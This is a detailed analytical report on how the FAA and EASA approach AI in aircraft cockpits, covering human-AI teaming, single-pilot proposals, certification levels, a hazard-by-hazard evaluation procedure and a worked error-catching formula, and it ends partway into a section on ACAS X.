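A pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study compared a delayed recommendation to a first officer's opinion. Delaying the recommendation may be useful, but the FAA would object to the comparison. Its roadmap includes the principle "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." In the FAA's view, AI can perform autopilot functions and affect the crew's duties, but it cannot be a copilot, take part in crew resource management, or be accountable for anything.

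### Why the FAA avoids human terms

The agency's main concern is responsibility. When automation takes over a task, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, who has to set out what people and the system must each do. Suppose an airline writes in its manual that "the assistant is responsible for checking the runway". If the runway is too short, nobody can tell from that sentence who should have prevented the error. It would be clearer to write that the software removes runways shorter than the required landing distance and the pilots check the weather. The manufacturer then has to show that the software works, and the pilots know what they still have to do.

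The FAA also argues that human terms mislead pilots about how a system fails. Automation may do a person's job in normal operation, but its modes and malfunctions differ from a person's. A tired first officer may hesitate or ask to hear a clearance again, which the captain can notice, whereas a runway-finding neural network can give a badly wrong position in the same format as a right one. The FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with such a system as they would with a colleague.

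The roadmap cites no experiment showing that a word such as "copilot" changes what pilots expect or do, so this second argument is plausible but untested. The argument about responsibility does not depend on such an experiment, because it concerns how people write requirements and manuals.

Two years earlier, Kaliardos had raised an engineering objection to descriptions of human-automation teaming, which often include shared situation awareness, mutual trust and two-way communication of intent. Kaliardos points out that these are qualities of good human teams, and that an engineer cannot build or approve "trust" in a computer without knowing what the computer should do.

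Approval rules use human terms only to describe a system's effects on people. For example, the FAA requires cockpit controls to be convenient and to prevent confusion. Evaluators need pilots to judge whether a control meets this requirement, but they know that the confusion to look for is the pilot's.

Kaliardos uses the TCAS traffic display to show how to replace a vague term with specific functions. Many people would say the display provides situation awareness. More specifically, it helps pilots find other aircraft through the window, gives them confidence that the system is working, and lets them prepare for a manoeuvre in case of an alert. Evaluators can test whether it does these things. Pilots may still experience a system as a teammate, but Kaliardos wants manufacturers to define its functions separately from that impression.

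### What EASA means by teaming

The FAA's roadmap emphasizes AI as a tool, and The Air Current described the roadmap as a sign of alignment with an emerging industry consensus. There is less agreement on vocabulary. EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, uses "human-AI teaming" for two arrangements.

| | Cooperation (Level 2A) | Collaboration (Level 2B) |
|---|---|---|
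| Goal | The system helps the person achieve the person's own goal | The person and the system work jointly towards a shared goal |
| Division of tasks | The designer sets it in advance | It can change in real time |
| Picture of the situation | The two need not share one | The two share one |
| Communication | The system reports its decisions and actions, but communication is not central | Communication is essential |

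In EASA's example of collaboration, a pilot and an AI system descend an aircraft together. The system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Only one of them can have a given task at a time. The designer fixes the full list of tasks the system may perform, but during collaboration, the tasks assigned to it can change within that list.

Under both arrangements, the person oversees the system, can override it and remains accountable for the operation. The FAA holds the designer and maintainer accountable for the AI itself. These positions are compatible, and responsibility works similarly with an autopilot.

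Cooperation is hard to distinguish from ordinary automation, because a conventional autothrottle also follows a preset division of tasks and shows the pilot what it is doing. Collaboration differs more from ordinary automation but may take longer to arrive. Drogoul and Palanque (2024) compared EASA's plans with their own seven-level scale of human-system collaboration and concluded that only three of the levels would be available in aviation in the coming years.

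EASA also has some reservations about human terms. To avoid personification, it calls the data a system holds "situation representation", but it then returns to "shared situation awareness" because that is easier to read. It also predicts that AI systems will soon become "teammates", and it applies crew resource management to people and AI. One of its examples of teaming is an imaginary system named Proxima, although the FAA gives names such as Siri and Alexa as examples of personification. The language has carried over into EASA's rulemaking, where a formal proposal is meant to help prepare for requirements on "AI-human teaming", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

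### What EASA asks designers to do

For task sharing, EASA wants a collaborative system to request a cross-check when procedures require it and to propose a better plan when it finds one. After a failure, the system should identify the cause and report the consequences to the pilot. It should also allow tasks to be reassigned during the flight. For example, a pilot could hand over radio communication for the rest of the flight, or have the system run a check while the pilot talks to a controller.

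EASA sees advantages and risks in spoken interaction. Pilots can use natural language without learning special commands, but both sides have more opportunity to misinterpret it. Fixed phrases, like those that pilots use on the radio, are less ambiguous but harder to remember. A system that uses natural speech should:

- acknowledge what the pilot wants
- look for signs in the pilot's replies and actions that the pilot has misunderstood it, then clear up the misunderstanding
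- avoid interrupting other conversations, except with something more urgent
- tell the pilot about its capabilities and limitations
- offer another way to communicate when speech works poorly

A mute button would not satisfy the last objective, because the information still has to reach the pilot.

EASA also expects teaming to change the errors that people make. A pilot might leave a task undone because they think the system is doing it. Pilots may also have to approve the system's actions more often, which gives them more chances to press the wrong button. EASA wants designers to build systems that check entries before acting on them, make errors easy to see and correct, and record them so that engineers can look for patterns.

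Much of this is good practice for any system. A programmed assistant with speech recognition could also interrupt a radio call, and a pilot could forget which tasks it was handling.

### Rewriting two requirements

One way to see how much of the dispute is about words is to turn teaming requirements into functions that someone can test. One of EASA's objectives is that a system should support "a shared situation awareness". For the diversion assistant, a manufacturer could write the following, with figures that are only illustrative:

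> The assistant displays the fuel, weather and runway information it used for its ranking, with the time of each item. When a pilot corrects an item, the assistant marks the correction and updates the ranking within three seconds. If two sources conflict on whether a runway is open, it displays both.

Engineers can test the response time on a bench. Evaluators can give the assistant an old weather report in a simulator and see whether crews notice.

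"Mutual trust", from Kaliardos's list, turns into two quite different requirements:

Crews accept sound rankings and reject unsafe ones, even when the assistant gives no warning. The assistant accepts a fuel entry within 500 kg of the gauge reading and asks the pilot to confirm any other entry. It never prevents the pilots from choosing an airport.

Evaluators can study how much crews rely on an AI system by planting errors in its advice, as they would for any adviser. The system's supposed trust in the crew is a check on data entry, and few people would call that trust in an older flight computer.

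Neither translation loses much that matters for safety. Both also require the manufacturer to decide things that the original phrases leave open, such as what happens when the pilot and the assistant disagree about the fuel. EASA supplies some of this detail in the notes to its objectives, which suggest features such as reading an entry back before acting on it. To this extent, the FAA and EASA could approve the same design while describing it differently.

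### What NASA's researchers think is new

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues at NASA, treats teaming as a more substantial change. The paper examines electric aircraft that take off vertically, such as proposed air taxis. It defines a human-machine team as people and machines working interdependently towards a collective goal. To be a teammate, a machine must be able to observe its surroundings, make decisions and learn from what happens, more independently than current systems can.

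By this definition, no current system is a teammate. Learned AI that stays fixed in service would have difficulty qualifying because it does not learn from what happens. But the researchers observe that people may treat a machine as a teammate if it merely appears to act independently, adapt and learn, which gives some support to the FAA's worry about appearances.

Their most useful concept is a mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the outcome. The person then has the added task of monitoring the machine. An air taxi might switch to a hover mode automatically below a certain speed, or slow itself down to a chosen hover point. These designs could differ in how much monitoring the pilot must do and what chances the pilot has to intervene. EASA's descent example has the same mismatch, since the pilot leaves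 the throttles to the system but remains accountable for the flight.

The often-cited Fitts report, on dividing work between people and machines, found that people are poor *passive* monitors. The researchers take this as a reason not to conclude that people are simply bad at monitoring. If passivity is the problem, designers may be able to improve monitoring by giving the pilot a more active part in the task.

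Neogi and colleagues also argue that existing cockpit rules, including section 25.1302, are based on the assumption that the aircraft is a tool and the pilots are responsible for it. The requirement for predictable behaviour can still apply to a system that shares tasks in new ways. But safety assessors normally predict from experience how a crew will respond to a failure, and they would need new simulator evidence for a new division of tasks.

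*Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025), the team's fuller review, identifies research gaps, including how the person and machine perform as a whole, how new divisions of tasks affect them, how they should communicate, how to show that AI components are correct and harmless, and how people deal with dangers that designers did not foresee.

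Figures from Neogi and colleagues show why this last gap matters. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of a set of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. In over 45% of those cases, no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Giving some of the pilot's tasks to a machine may therefore deprive the pilot of knowledge or practice needed in such an emergency. Research on human teams can help, but the researchers do not expect it to transfer directly to people working with machines.

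### Tasks that change hands

Real-time task allocation is difficult even when the manufacturer words the requirement carefully. If ten tasks can each be assigned to either the pilot or the system, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide the work and more than a million possible changes from one division to another (1,024 × 1,023). Many of these changes would never occur in practice. But if the designer permits only four divisions, there are just 12 possible changes (4 × 3), and pilots can practise them all.

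Pilots already sometimes lose track of which tasks the automation is handling, even though current systems allow far fewer ways to divide the work. The mode confusion on Asiana 214 involved only one task, controlling speed. EASA wants the display to show clearly which tasks are the pilot's and which are the system's, but a busy pilot may not look at it.

Programmed systems can also reallocate tasks, so this is partly an old problem. With learned AI, however, there may be no simple rule for when the system will propose or make a change. The manufacturer could avoid this by having a learned system recommend changes and using a short set of programmed rules to determine which are allowed. The system would be less flexible, but pilots could learn the rules.

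### A system that argues

EASA wants a collaborative system to give reasons for its proposals and to respond when the pilot rejects a proposal or argues against it. The FAA does not want pilots to think that they can negotiate with a system. Part of this conflict disappears when the two positions are turned into specific design requirements. For example, a manufacturer could specify that a diversion assistant offers an alternative once, states the main difference in fuel or weather, and does not repeat the proposal unless the data change.

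The harder case is when the pilot is right and the system is wrong. In the Hamburg scenario, if a pilot avoided Hanover because of its traffic, the system would rate the pilot's choice as worse. If it then recommended Hanover and gave reasons, it could persuade the pilot to abandon a good decision.

EASA also proposes that a system should detect poor decisions when time is short, perhaps using signs such as stress in the pilot's voice, and suggest better ones. It acknowledges that people can judge a decision only by the information available to the person who made it. Pilots often know things a system does not, such as what they have just heard from the cabin crew.

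Human crews face the same problem when a confident colleague is wrong, but crew members can ask each other what they know and how they know it. An evaluation of an AI system that argues should therefore include cases where the pilot starts with the better answer and record how often the system changes the pilot's mind.

### Speech that sounds competent

On a screen, an empty box for airport traffic would show the pilot that the assistant has no traffic data. Nothing in the spoken sentence "Hanover is open, with good weather and a long runway" shows that this data is missing. The sentence also sounds the same whether the weather report is five minutes or five hours old.

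EASA warns designers that human-like conversation may lead people to expect too much of a system, with "erroneous optimistic confidence", but this warning is not an experimental result. There is some evidence from a 2014 driving simulator experiment, in which Waytz, Heafner and Epley found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. They did not measure whether people caught the car's mistakes, so the result does not show that the extra trust was dangerous.

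Evidence from conversational assistants in aircraft is weaker. In Arnold and colleagues' Telluride simulation, most pilots who had the chatbot did not consult it on the second flight, so a conversational interface does not guarantee reliance. The researchers also did not give anyone the chatbot's wrong advice in another format, so they could not measure the effect of conversation itself.

Developers are still working on AI for the cockpit, and Ryan reported on demonstrations in Cologne in September 2026. A successful demonstration can show what a system can do, but to find out whether pilots would accept a mistake spoken fluently, researchers would have to include mistakes and compare speech with an ordinary display.

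### Could a system replace the second pilot?

Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots are the most direct test of the idea of an AI copilot. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which could let airlines use fewer pilots on long flights. They argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that advanced systems, new procedures and training could make this possible and perhaps lead to single-pilot flights.

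The Dutch and German aerospace centres studied the proposal on behalf of EASA. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares the proposal with normal two-pilot flying, task by task. It draws on interviews, a survey of pilots, earlier research and two simulator experiments.

| What the second pilot does | What the study found about replacing it |
|---|---|
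| Checks the other pilot's actions and decisions | Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no solution for the rest |
| Notices when the other pilot is ill or impaired | In an earlier simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. No single instrument could detect every form of it |
| Helps immediately in an emergency | A pilot who has just woken may be impaired for up to 35 minutes |

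During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot who was alone in the cockpit made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport. The pilots discovered the error only when the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A system like the diversion assistant might have prevented the error, but it would replace only one of the second pilot's checks.

Some results were more favourable. In one of the experiments, pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest period, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. However, 80% of crews in that experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

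Rutten and colleagues concluded that it is not currently possible to demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots. This is weaker than a finding that the proposal is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the remaining pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems work. AI has also advanced since the report came out in June 2025, and newer software may be able to check more of a pilot's decisions, but a manufacturer would still have to show this for each function. Calling the software a copilot would make it easy to overlook functions it does not perform, such as noticing that the pilot has started sweating.

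Pilots' organisations oppose the change. In a paper for ICAO, IFALPA accepts that automation can make flying with two pilots safer, but argues that it cannot compensate for having only one. It also doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level, which goes further than the study's conclusion about what is possible now. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots in Europe, took the study as a sign that progress towards single-pilot airliners had stopped for now, according to FLYER. Manufacturers and pilots both have a financial interest in the outcome, so neither side's confidence can substitute for test results.

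By January 2025, EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Manufacturers therefore have several years to let independent researchers test the monitoring and cross-checking systems that this study could not assess.

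## Where do the FAA and EASA draw the line?

EASA's 2024 concept paper has a table that sorts AI systems by level and shows where existing human factors guidance is enough. It gives a virtual copilot for single-pilot flights as an example of AI that needs new guidance. The FAA's roadmap has no such table. FAA specialists work out with each manufacturer whether AI has introduced something that existing rules cannot handle.

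### The FAA's two questions

The FAA asks what is unique to AI that existing regulations and guidance cannot address. It then asks whether to modify them or write something new, such as a special condition.

Both questions accompany a diagram of the engineering process, which runs from requirements for the whole aircraft down to individual pieces of software and hardware, then back up through testing. The FAA answers the first question in some detail for software, citing the broken chain of requirements and failures that analysts may be unable to identify. The FAA and NASA are studying a possible substitute in which a manufacturer would argue that its system has three "overarching properties". *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people want, *correctness* means the system behaves as specified, and *innocuity* means anything else it does is harmless.

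The roadmap has no comparable analysis of the pilot's side. None of its seven research topics is about how pilots use AI, although it mentions explainability elsewhere. The FAA expects to apply conventional human factors standards as far as possible, but gives no test for recognising risks those standards do not cover.

An evaluator can still apply the two questions to a human factors problem. Section 25.1302's requirement for predictable behaviour makes sense for the airport recogniser, so the regulation itself has no gap. Compliance is difficult to show, however, when the manufacturer may not know the recogniser's limitations. The answer to the second question would probably be new guidance, for example on how reliably a monitor must detect unfamiliar scenes.

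### Issue papers and special conditions

That answer affects which legal route the FAA can use. Under section 21.16 of the US aviation regulations, the FAA writes a special condition when a novel or unusual design feature makes existing standards inadequate or inappropriate for an aircraft, engine or propeller. The special condition must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations.

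A neural network may well count as novel, but novelty is not enough unless the existing rules are also inadequate. Section 25.1302 is so general that it would be hard to call it inadequate for pilots who use the network. Most human factors questions about AI would therefore end up in issue papers.

Issue papers suit a technology with such varied uses, and the FAA doubts that one kind of evidence could work for all of them. But issue papers usually stay between the agency and the applicant, whereas the FAA publishes special conditions. If the maker of the airport recogniser and the FAA agreed on a way of testing pilots over snow, the next manufacturer might never hear about it.

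The FAA planned to turn this experience into public policy in stages:

- A draft policy statement, due by the end of 2024, would tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss it with the FAA early. This would include AI that helps to write documents.
- A draft memo, due at the same time, would list considerations for the FAA and applicants to discuss and record in issue papers.
- Position papers, due in early 2026, would set out stable policy on particular uses of AI, based on several issue papers for each use.
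- Advisory circulars would follow, with no date.

It is still unclear whether the FAA has issued any of them. The roadmap's descriptions of these documents do not mention pilots, so even if the FAA published them on schedule, they might not contain a test for human factors.

The planned policy statement does make one aspect of oversight depend on the technique used. The FAA often delegates compliance work to a manufacturer's authorised staff, but it says it will be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel or unusual. The FAA would therefore oversee the manufacturer of the neural autothrottle more closely, even if it treated every question about the pilot as an ordinary automation issue.

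### EASA's table

For each level in its table, EASA estimates how much AI will change the way people interact with the system, then says what guidance the change requires.

| Level | One of EASA's examples | Expected change in interaction | Human factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A cockpit display that improves visual detection of other aircraft | None | Existing rules, such as 25.1302 |
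| 1B | An assistant that suggests the best diversion | Medium | New guidance on explainability |
| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for approach automatically | Medium | Adapted rules and new objectives |
| 2B | A virtual copilot for single-pilot flights | High | Adapted rules and new objectives, including for collaboration |
| 3A | One person on the ground managing several drones | Very high | Level 2 guidance and more still to come |
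| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | No operator remains | None during operation |

The diversion assistant is at Level 1B because it helps pilots decide but takes no action itself. Its manufacturer would work out what explanation pilots need for each output that affects their task, then show that the explanation is clear and relevant.

EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include the system's goal, its sources and any trade-off between safety, operations and cost. For example, if the assistant prefers airports where the airline has maintenance staff, pilots should be able to see that this affected the ranking. They would need the same information from a programmed assistant. EASA also suggests that users should understand the assumptions and context behind the system's training, which is more specific to learned AI.

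EASA's reason for requiring explanations also applies to automation in general. It expects AI systems to take on more authority, which will leave people less aware of the logic behind automatic decisions. Programmed systems can have the same effect. The table therefore shows how much a person's work is likely to change, but not how much of that change comes from machine learning.

At Levels 2A and 2B, EASA adds objectives on teaming, ways of interacting (such as speech), error management, workload, alerts and adapting the interface to the user. It wrote some of these for AI and adapted others from existing cockpit requirements. EASA expects a "medium" change in interaction at both 1B and 2A, so the added objectives have more to do with the system's new authority to act than with a larger change in interaction.

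### From guidance to a proposed rule

In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. It had also used special conditions to extend the 25.1302 requirement to gas airships and aircraft that take off vertically. The two agencies thus have similar legal tools, but a manufacturer in Europe can read a list of likely human factors objectives before it starts a project.

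The rules that EASA proposed in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, apply to Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone training site, the proposal excludes:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in service
- hybrid AI, which combines techniques, where the safety impact is high
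- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check

The manufacturer would rate each hazard from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no effect. This rating and the hazard's likelihood would determine an assurance level between 2 and 6. The proposed rules' section on human-centred design covers the main subjects of EASA's 2024 guidance: operational explainability, shared situation awareness, changing task allocation and error management.

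In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a feature in the aviation training press, EASA explains that it classifies AI by authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion, which it also uses for conventional systems. It limits criticality at first, so EASA's proposal offers no ready-made route to approval for the most safety-critical systems, however good their human factors work is. EASA also expects manufacturers to train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled process, which is close to the FAA's position on learning in service.

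The European Cockpit Association, quoted in the same feature, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work at its current maturity. It wants AI certified to the same standards as other aviation systems, which sounds like the FAA's approach. But it also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such work if people cannot understand or track how the systems reach their results. Applied strictly, that condition could exclude a neural autothrottle that pilots find no harder to supervise than the old one.

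EASA set an initial deadline of 10 February 2026 for comments, but Ryan reports that the comment period closed in March. In September, EASA's responses to the comments and its second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, were still pending. Until that second stage is complete, a cockpit manufacturer cannot tell exactly how the new specifications will fit with section 25.1302. The new specifications could duplicate existing requirements for clear information and error management, or refer to them and add only what AI needs.

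### Why Europe is writing separate rules

EASA's proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI and did not start from the question of whether ordinary human factors practice was adequate. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and Article 108 of the Act brings them into future aviation rules.

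The Act treats some familiar automation problems as AI problems. Under its article on human oversight, people who oversee high-risk AI should be able to remain aware of automation bias. The students in Skitka's study showed this bias when they used a simple programmed aid. The FAA's rule would leave the same problem to existing practice unless AI changed the risk.

EASA has some room to fit the law's demands into established practice. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows over-reliance moving from EASA's ethics guidance to its human factors guidance. The change is sensible because human factors specialists already know how to test for over-reliance, while an ethics review might only record it as a concern.

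The FAA worked under a different kind of mandate. For national AI policy, its roadmap cites a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order did not require separate human factors rules for cockpit AI, so the agency could start by presuming that existing practice applies.

The United Kingdom left EASA's system at the end of 2020, and in 2023 its government proposed that existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's advice to make a risk-based case for the SafeTeam traffic assistant fits that approach. The advice resembles the FAA's project-by-project method, and the provider has the same difficulty predicting what evidence the regulator will want.

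### What EASA's 2026 draft adds

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposed issue extends the earlier guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from stored facts and rules.

Special treatment may also apply to symbolic AI, which has not learned its task through training. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, which draws its own inferences from its facts and rules, from a traditional program, in which engineers write every rule into the code and can trace it. A symbolic assistant could therefore count as AI, while a traditional program that gave the same advice would not.

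EASA first decides whether a system is AI, based on the technique it uses. It then assigns each AI system a level based on whether a person uses it directly, who makes the decision and how much authority the system has. A new Level 0 covers software that gathers or analyses information but has no direct user and no link to a decision.

For Level 3, the draft describes two substitutes for continuous human supervision. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in place of a person. Remote oversight has the problem Bainbridge described, because the person may not know what is happening when the alert arrives. If the system does not detect its own error, the person may receive no alert. EASA will need to set human factors objectives for the person who waits for the alert as well as for the display that delivers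 it.

The draft also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". If AI demonstrably makes an operation safer overall, EASA could lower the AI's required assurance level by one step. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. Some of the evidence could come from service experience, including shadow operations in which the system gathers data from real conditions.

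This idea has merit, since a rule based only on failures could keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit. But the benefit depends on how people use the system, and they can make new errors even when the overall score improves, as Skitka's students did. Shadow operations would not reveal those errors if nobody was relying on the output. Before lowering an assurance level, EASA should require evidence from people who have used the system long enough to depend on it.

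### The shared engineering standard

The FAA and EASA are more likely to agree on how to develop AI than on how to classify its effects on people. Both support the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on machine learning, whose guidelines are still a draft. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites an aeronautical AI process standard that was in open consultation in 2025.

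The standard should help fill the gaps in software assurance that the FAA identified. It could, for example, give manufacturers and regulators a common way to judge whether training data represent the conditions in which a system will operate. It covers the development process, so it is unlikely to settle whether pilots will notice a wrong recommendation or how much explanation they need.

The agencies know each other's positions well. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, among the members of the group that helped develop EASA's proposal. The FAA's membership does not mean it endorses the result, and it has not adopted EASA's levels in its own roadmap or automation framework. A manufacturer selling in both markets may therefore be able to use the same engineering evidence for both agencies, but may have to organise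 its human factors evidence differently for each.

### How each test could misjudge a system

EASA's levels could require too much work for a simple change. The neural autothrottle acts by itself under the pilot's supervision, so it would probably fall at Level 2A. Its manufacturer would then have to consider objectives on teaming, workload and error management, even though pilots could not perceive the change and would use the autothrottle exactly as before. Much of the existing evidence might satisfy those objectives, but the manufacturer would still have to show that it does. The FAA's question about added risk leads more directly to the right checks, which are of the modes, the display and the training.

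The levels could also lead to too few requirements. EASA's example of a Level 1A system is a display that helps pilots detect other aircraft. If a neural network does the detecting, it might work well in tests but often miss white gliders against bright cloud, a weakness that nobody has found. Pilots who rely on the display might look out of the window less, and nothing would alert them to a glider that the display had missed.

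EASA expects the pilot's work to stay the same at this level, but similar predictions about pilots' behaviour were wrong for Air France 447 and the 737 MAX. The display would still have to comply with section 25.1302, and EASA would examine the training data. However, nothing in the table prompts an evaluator to measure how often pilots look outside. Under the FAA's rule, there would be reason to investigate further because the manufacturer cannot list what the network misses.

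A different system could pass the FAA's test too easily. Suppose an assistant can take over or return any of ten tasks during a flight. With so many ways to divide the tasks, the risk that pilots lose track of what the assistant is doing could be much greater than with programmed automation. But pilots lose track of programmed automation too, so an evaluator could conclude that AI has introduced no new risk and apply existing practice. EASA would probably put this assistant at Level 2B and ask for evidence on how the pilot and the system exchange tasks.

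The FAA's guidance on 25.1302 could lead to the same scrutiny, because it calls for closer examination of new ways of operating, but only if the evaluator recognised that a familiar kind of error had become more likely. The roadmap's exception does not help, because it covers only risks that other automation might not have, and not risks that AI might increase.

The same exception could cover too much if it is read broadly. Almost any neural network might behave in ways its designers cannot fully list, including the one Collins trained to recommend cruise altitudes. Yet the pilot's task with that network is the same as it was with the older algorithm. Studying the network's errors would be reasonable, but a separate programme of human factors work would need some evidence that pilots find those errors harder to catch than the old algorithm's.

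### Do levels hide too much?

Kaliardos objects to levels in general, arguing that they hide the details of what a system does. Zhang and colleagues' diversion experiment gives a way to test this. One version of their system recommended airports, which would put it at Level 1B if it used AI. Another highlighted possible problems at nearby airports but made no recommendation. A manufacturer could claim Level 1A for that version by describing it as helping pilots perceive information.

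Some pilots relied too much on each version when Hamburg closed. Under EASA's table, only the first version would need new guidance on explainability, even though both influenced the pilots' choice.

A single level can also contain systems that need different evaluations. EASA's examples at Level 1B include a diversion assistant and a tool that helps controllers sequence arriving aircraft. Pilots would rarely use the assistant, so evaluators need to know whether someone with little experience of it can spot a bad ranking. Controllers would use the sequencing tool all day, so it matters more whether they still check its advice after months of good results.

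EASA's method restores some of this detail. From Level 1B upwards, the manufacturer has to consider each output that affects the user's task, which should reveal that the two tools need different explanations. A company can also use the level to see early what EASA will expect, which confidential issue papers don't allow. Kaliardos's objection is therefore less serious when the level leads to a closer look at the system's functions.

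Level 1A has no such follow-up on AI. A manufacturer can avoid the new objectives by describing its system as an aid to perception, and the regulator may accept that description before anyone has watched pilots use the system. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. To answer that for the traffic display, evaluators would have to find out whether pilots keep looking out of the window.

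## How can one decide for a particular system?

Evaluators have to study an AI traffic display to find out whether it stops pilots looking out of the window, because they cannot tell from its level or the word "AI". The procedure below examines one hazard at a time. It combines the FAA's exception for added risk, EASA's questions for applicants and Kaliardos's focus on what the operator perceives. No regulator has adopted it as an official method.

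1. State what the system is for, what the operator does with its output and how it behaves from the operator's point of view. EASA suggests also asking what the system should not be used for.
2. Apply existing practice, including the safety assessment, evaluations with representative operators and training. Fix the problems this finds.
3. For each hazard that remains, ask whether a programmed system doing the same job would pose it as often and as visibly.
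4. If not, name the property of the AI that makes the difference.
5. Choose a remedy: an adapted means of compliance, a new requirement or a narrower function.

The second step can remove a lot of work from the later ones. Kirwan and colleagues describe a review of an AI assistant that suggests the order for aircraft using a single runway. The reviewers realised that if the link to the controller's screen failed, the screen would keep showing an old order. Aircraft from a flying school could also turn up without a place in the sequence. In an early trial, some participants missed the arrows that marked a change of order. A conventionally programmed assistant could have all three problems, and designers can fix them without any theory of AI.

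The third step is to consider how often errors occur and how easy they are to notice, because a familiar kind of error can become more common or harder to spot. When no programmed system can do the job, as with open-ended conversation, the best comparison is with how people do it now, although this does not separate the effects of AI from those of automating the task at all.

In the fourth step, "it is a black box" is too vague to suggest a remedy. A more specific description, such as "the manufacturer cannot list the scenes in which it fails", suggests adding a monitor for unfamiliar scenes. Similarly, "retraining changes answers that nobody meant to change" suggests comparing the versions before and after retraining.

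An adapted means of compliance is appropriate when an existing requirement still makes sense but the usual evidence does not show that the system meets it. A new requirement is needed when no existing one covers the hazard. If nobody can produce convincing evidence at a reasonable cost, the manufacturer should narrow the function. This fits the FAA's plan to gain experience with less critical functions before allowing AI in more critical ones.

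### Why equal accuracy need not mean equal risk

Two systems can make the same number of errors and still differ in how many get past the operator. Let *p* be the chance of an error each time someone uses the system, *s* the share of errors that the system flags, and *d* the chance that the operator catches an error it does not flag. If operators deal correctly with every flagged error, then:

uncaught errors per use = *p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

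Suppose a programmed adviser and a learned one each make one error in 1,000 uses. All the figures are invented, and a comparison of real systems could give the opposite result.

| | Programmed adviser | Learned adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *p* | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of errors flagged, *s* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of catching an unflagged error, *d* | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Uncaught errors per use | 0.00005 | 0.00035 |

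In a million uses, each adviser makes 1,000 errors. The programmed one flags 900, and operators catch 50 of the other 100, so 50 get through. The learned one flags 500, and operators catch 150 of the other 500, so 350 get through, seven times as many. Most of the gap comes from flagging, because the learned adviser leaves five times as many errors unflagged, while operators are 1.4 times as likely to miss each unflagged error. The learned adviser would have to make one-seventh as many errors for only 50 to get through.

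These totals depend on the assumption about flagged errors. If operators mishandle a tenth of those errors, the totals rise to 140 and 400 per million uses, and the ratio falls to about three. Operators may well mishandle some if false alarms are too frequent. An adviser that flags 90% of its errors but also 1% of its correct answers would produce about 11 false alarms for every real one.

Engineers can measure *s* by running the system on cases where they know the right answer. At this error rate, they would need about 100,000 cases to collect 100 errors. If the system flagged 90 of those errors, the true share could be between about 82% and 95%. The cases should include unfamiliar conditions, where a monitor may work less well. Flagging depends on an indication of confidence and on checks that inputs and outputs stay within set limits, and EASA asks for both in its guidance.

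Evaluators can measure *d* by planting unflagged errors in a simulator, as they would for the diversion assistant. If six of 12 crews caught the error, the true chance of catching it could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Designers can raise *d* by making errors easier to see. For example, a visual landing system in EASA's guidance shows the pilot an enlarged image of the runway with the corners it has found, so the pilot can see if one is misplaced.

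The formula counts errors but doesn't account for how much harm they do, so evaluators should apply it separately to each kind of error. It also gives no result for an untested system. Its main use is to show which measurement is missing.

### ACAS X

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the FAA has approved ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and ICAO ratified it in November 2022. Its software works quite differently from TCAS's, but the pilot's task is almost the same.

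*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains how ACAS X differs from TCAS. TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies many handwritten rules. A few changes to those rules took nearly six years to develop and validate. For ACAS X, engineers instead describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assign a numerical penalty to each undesirable event. A computer then calculates the best advisory for each situation.

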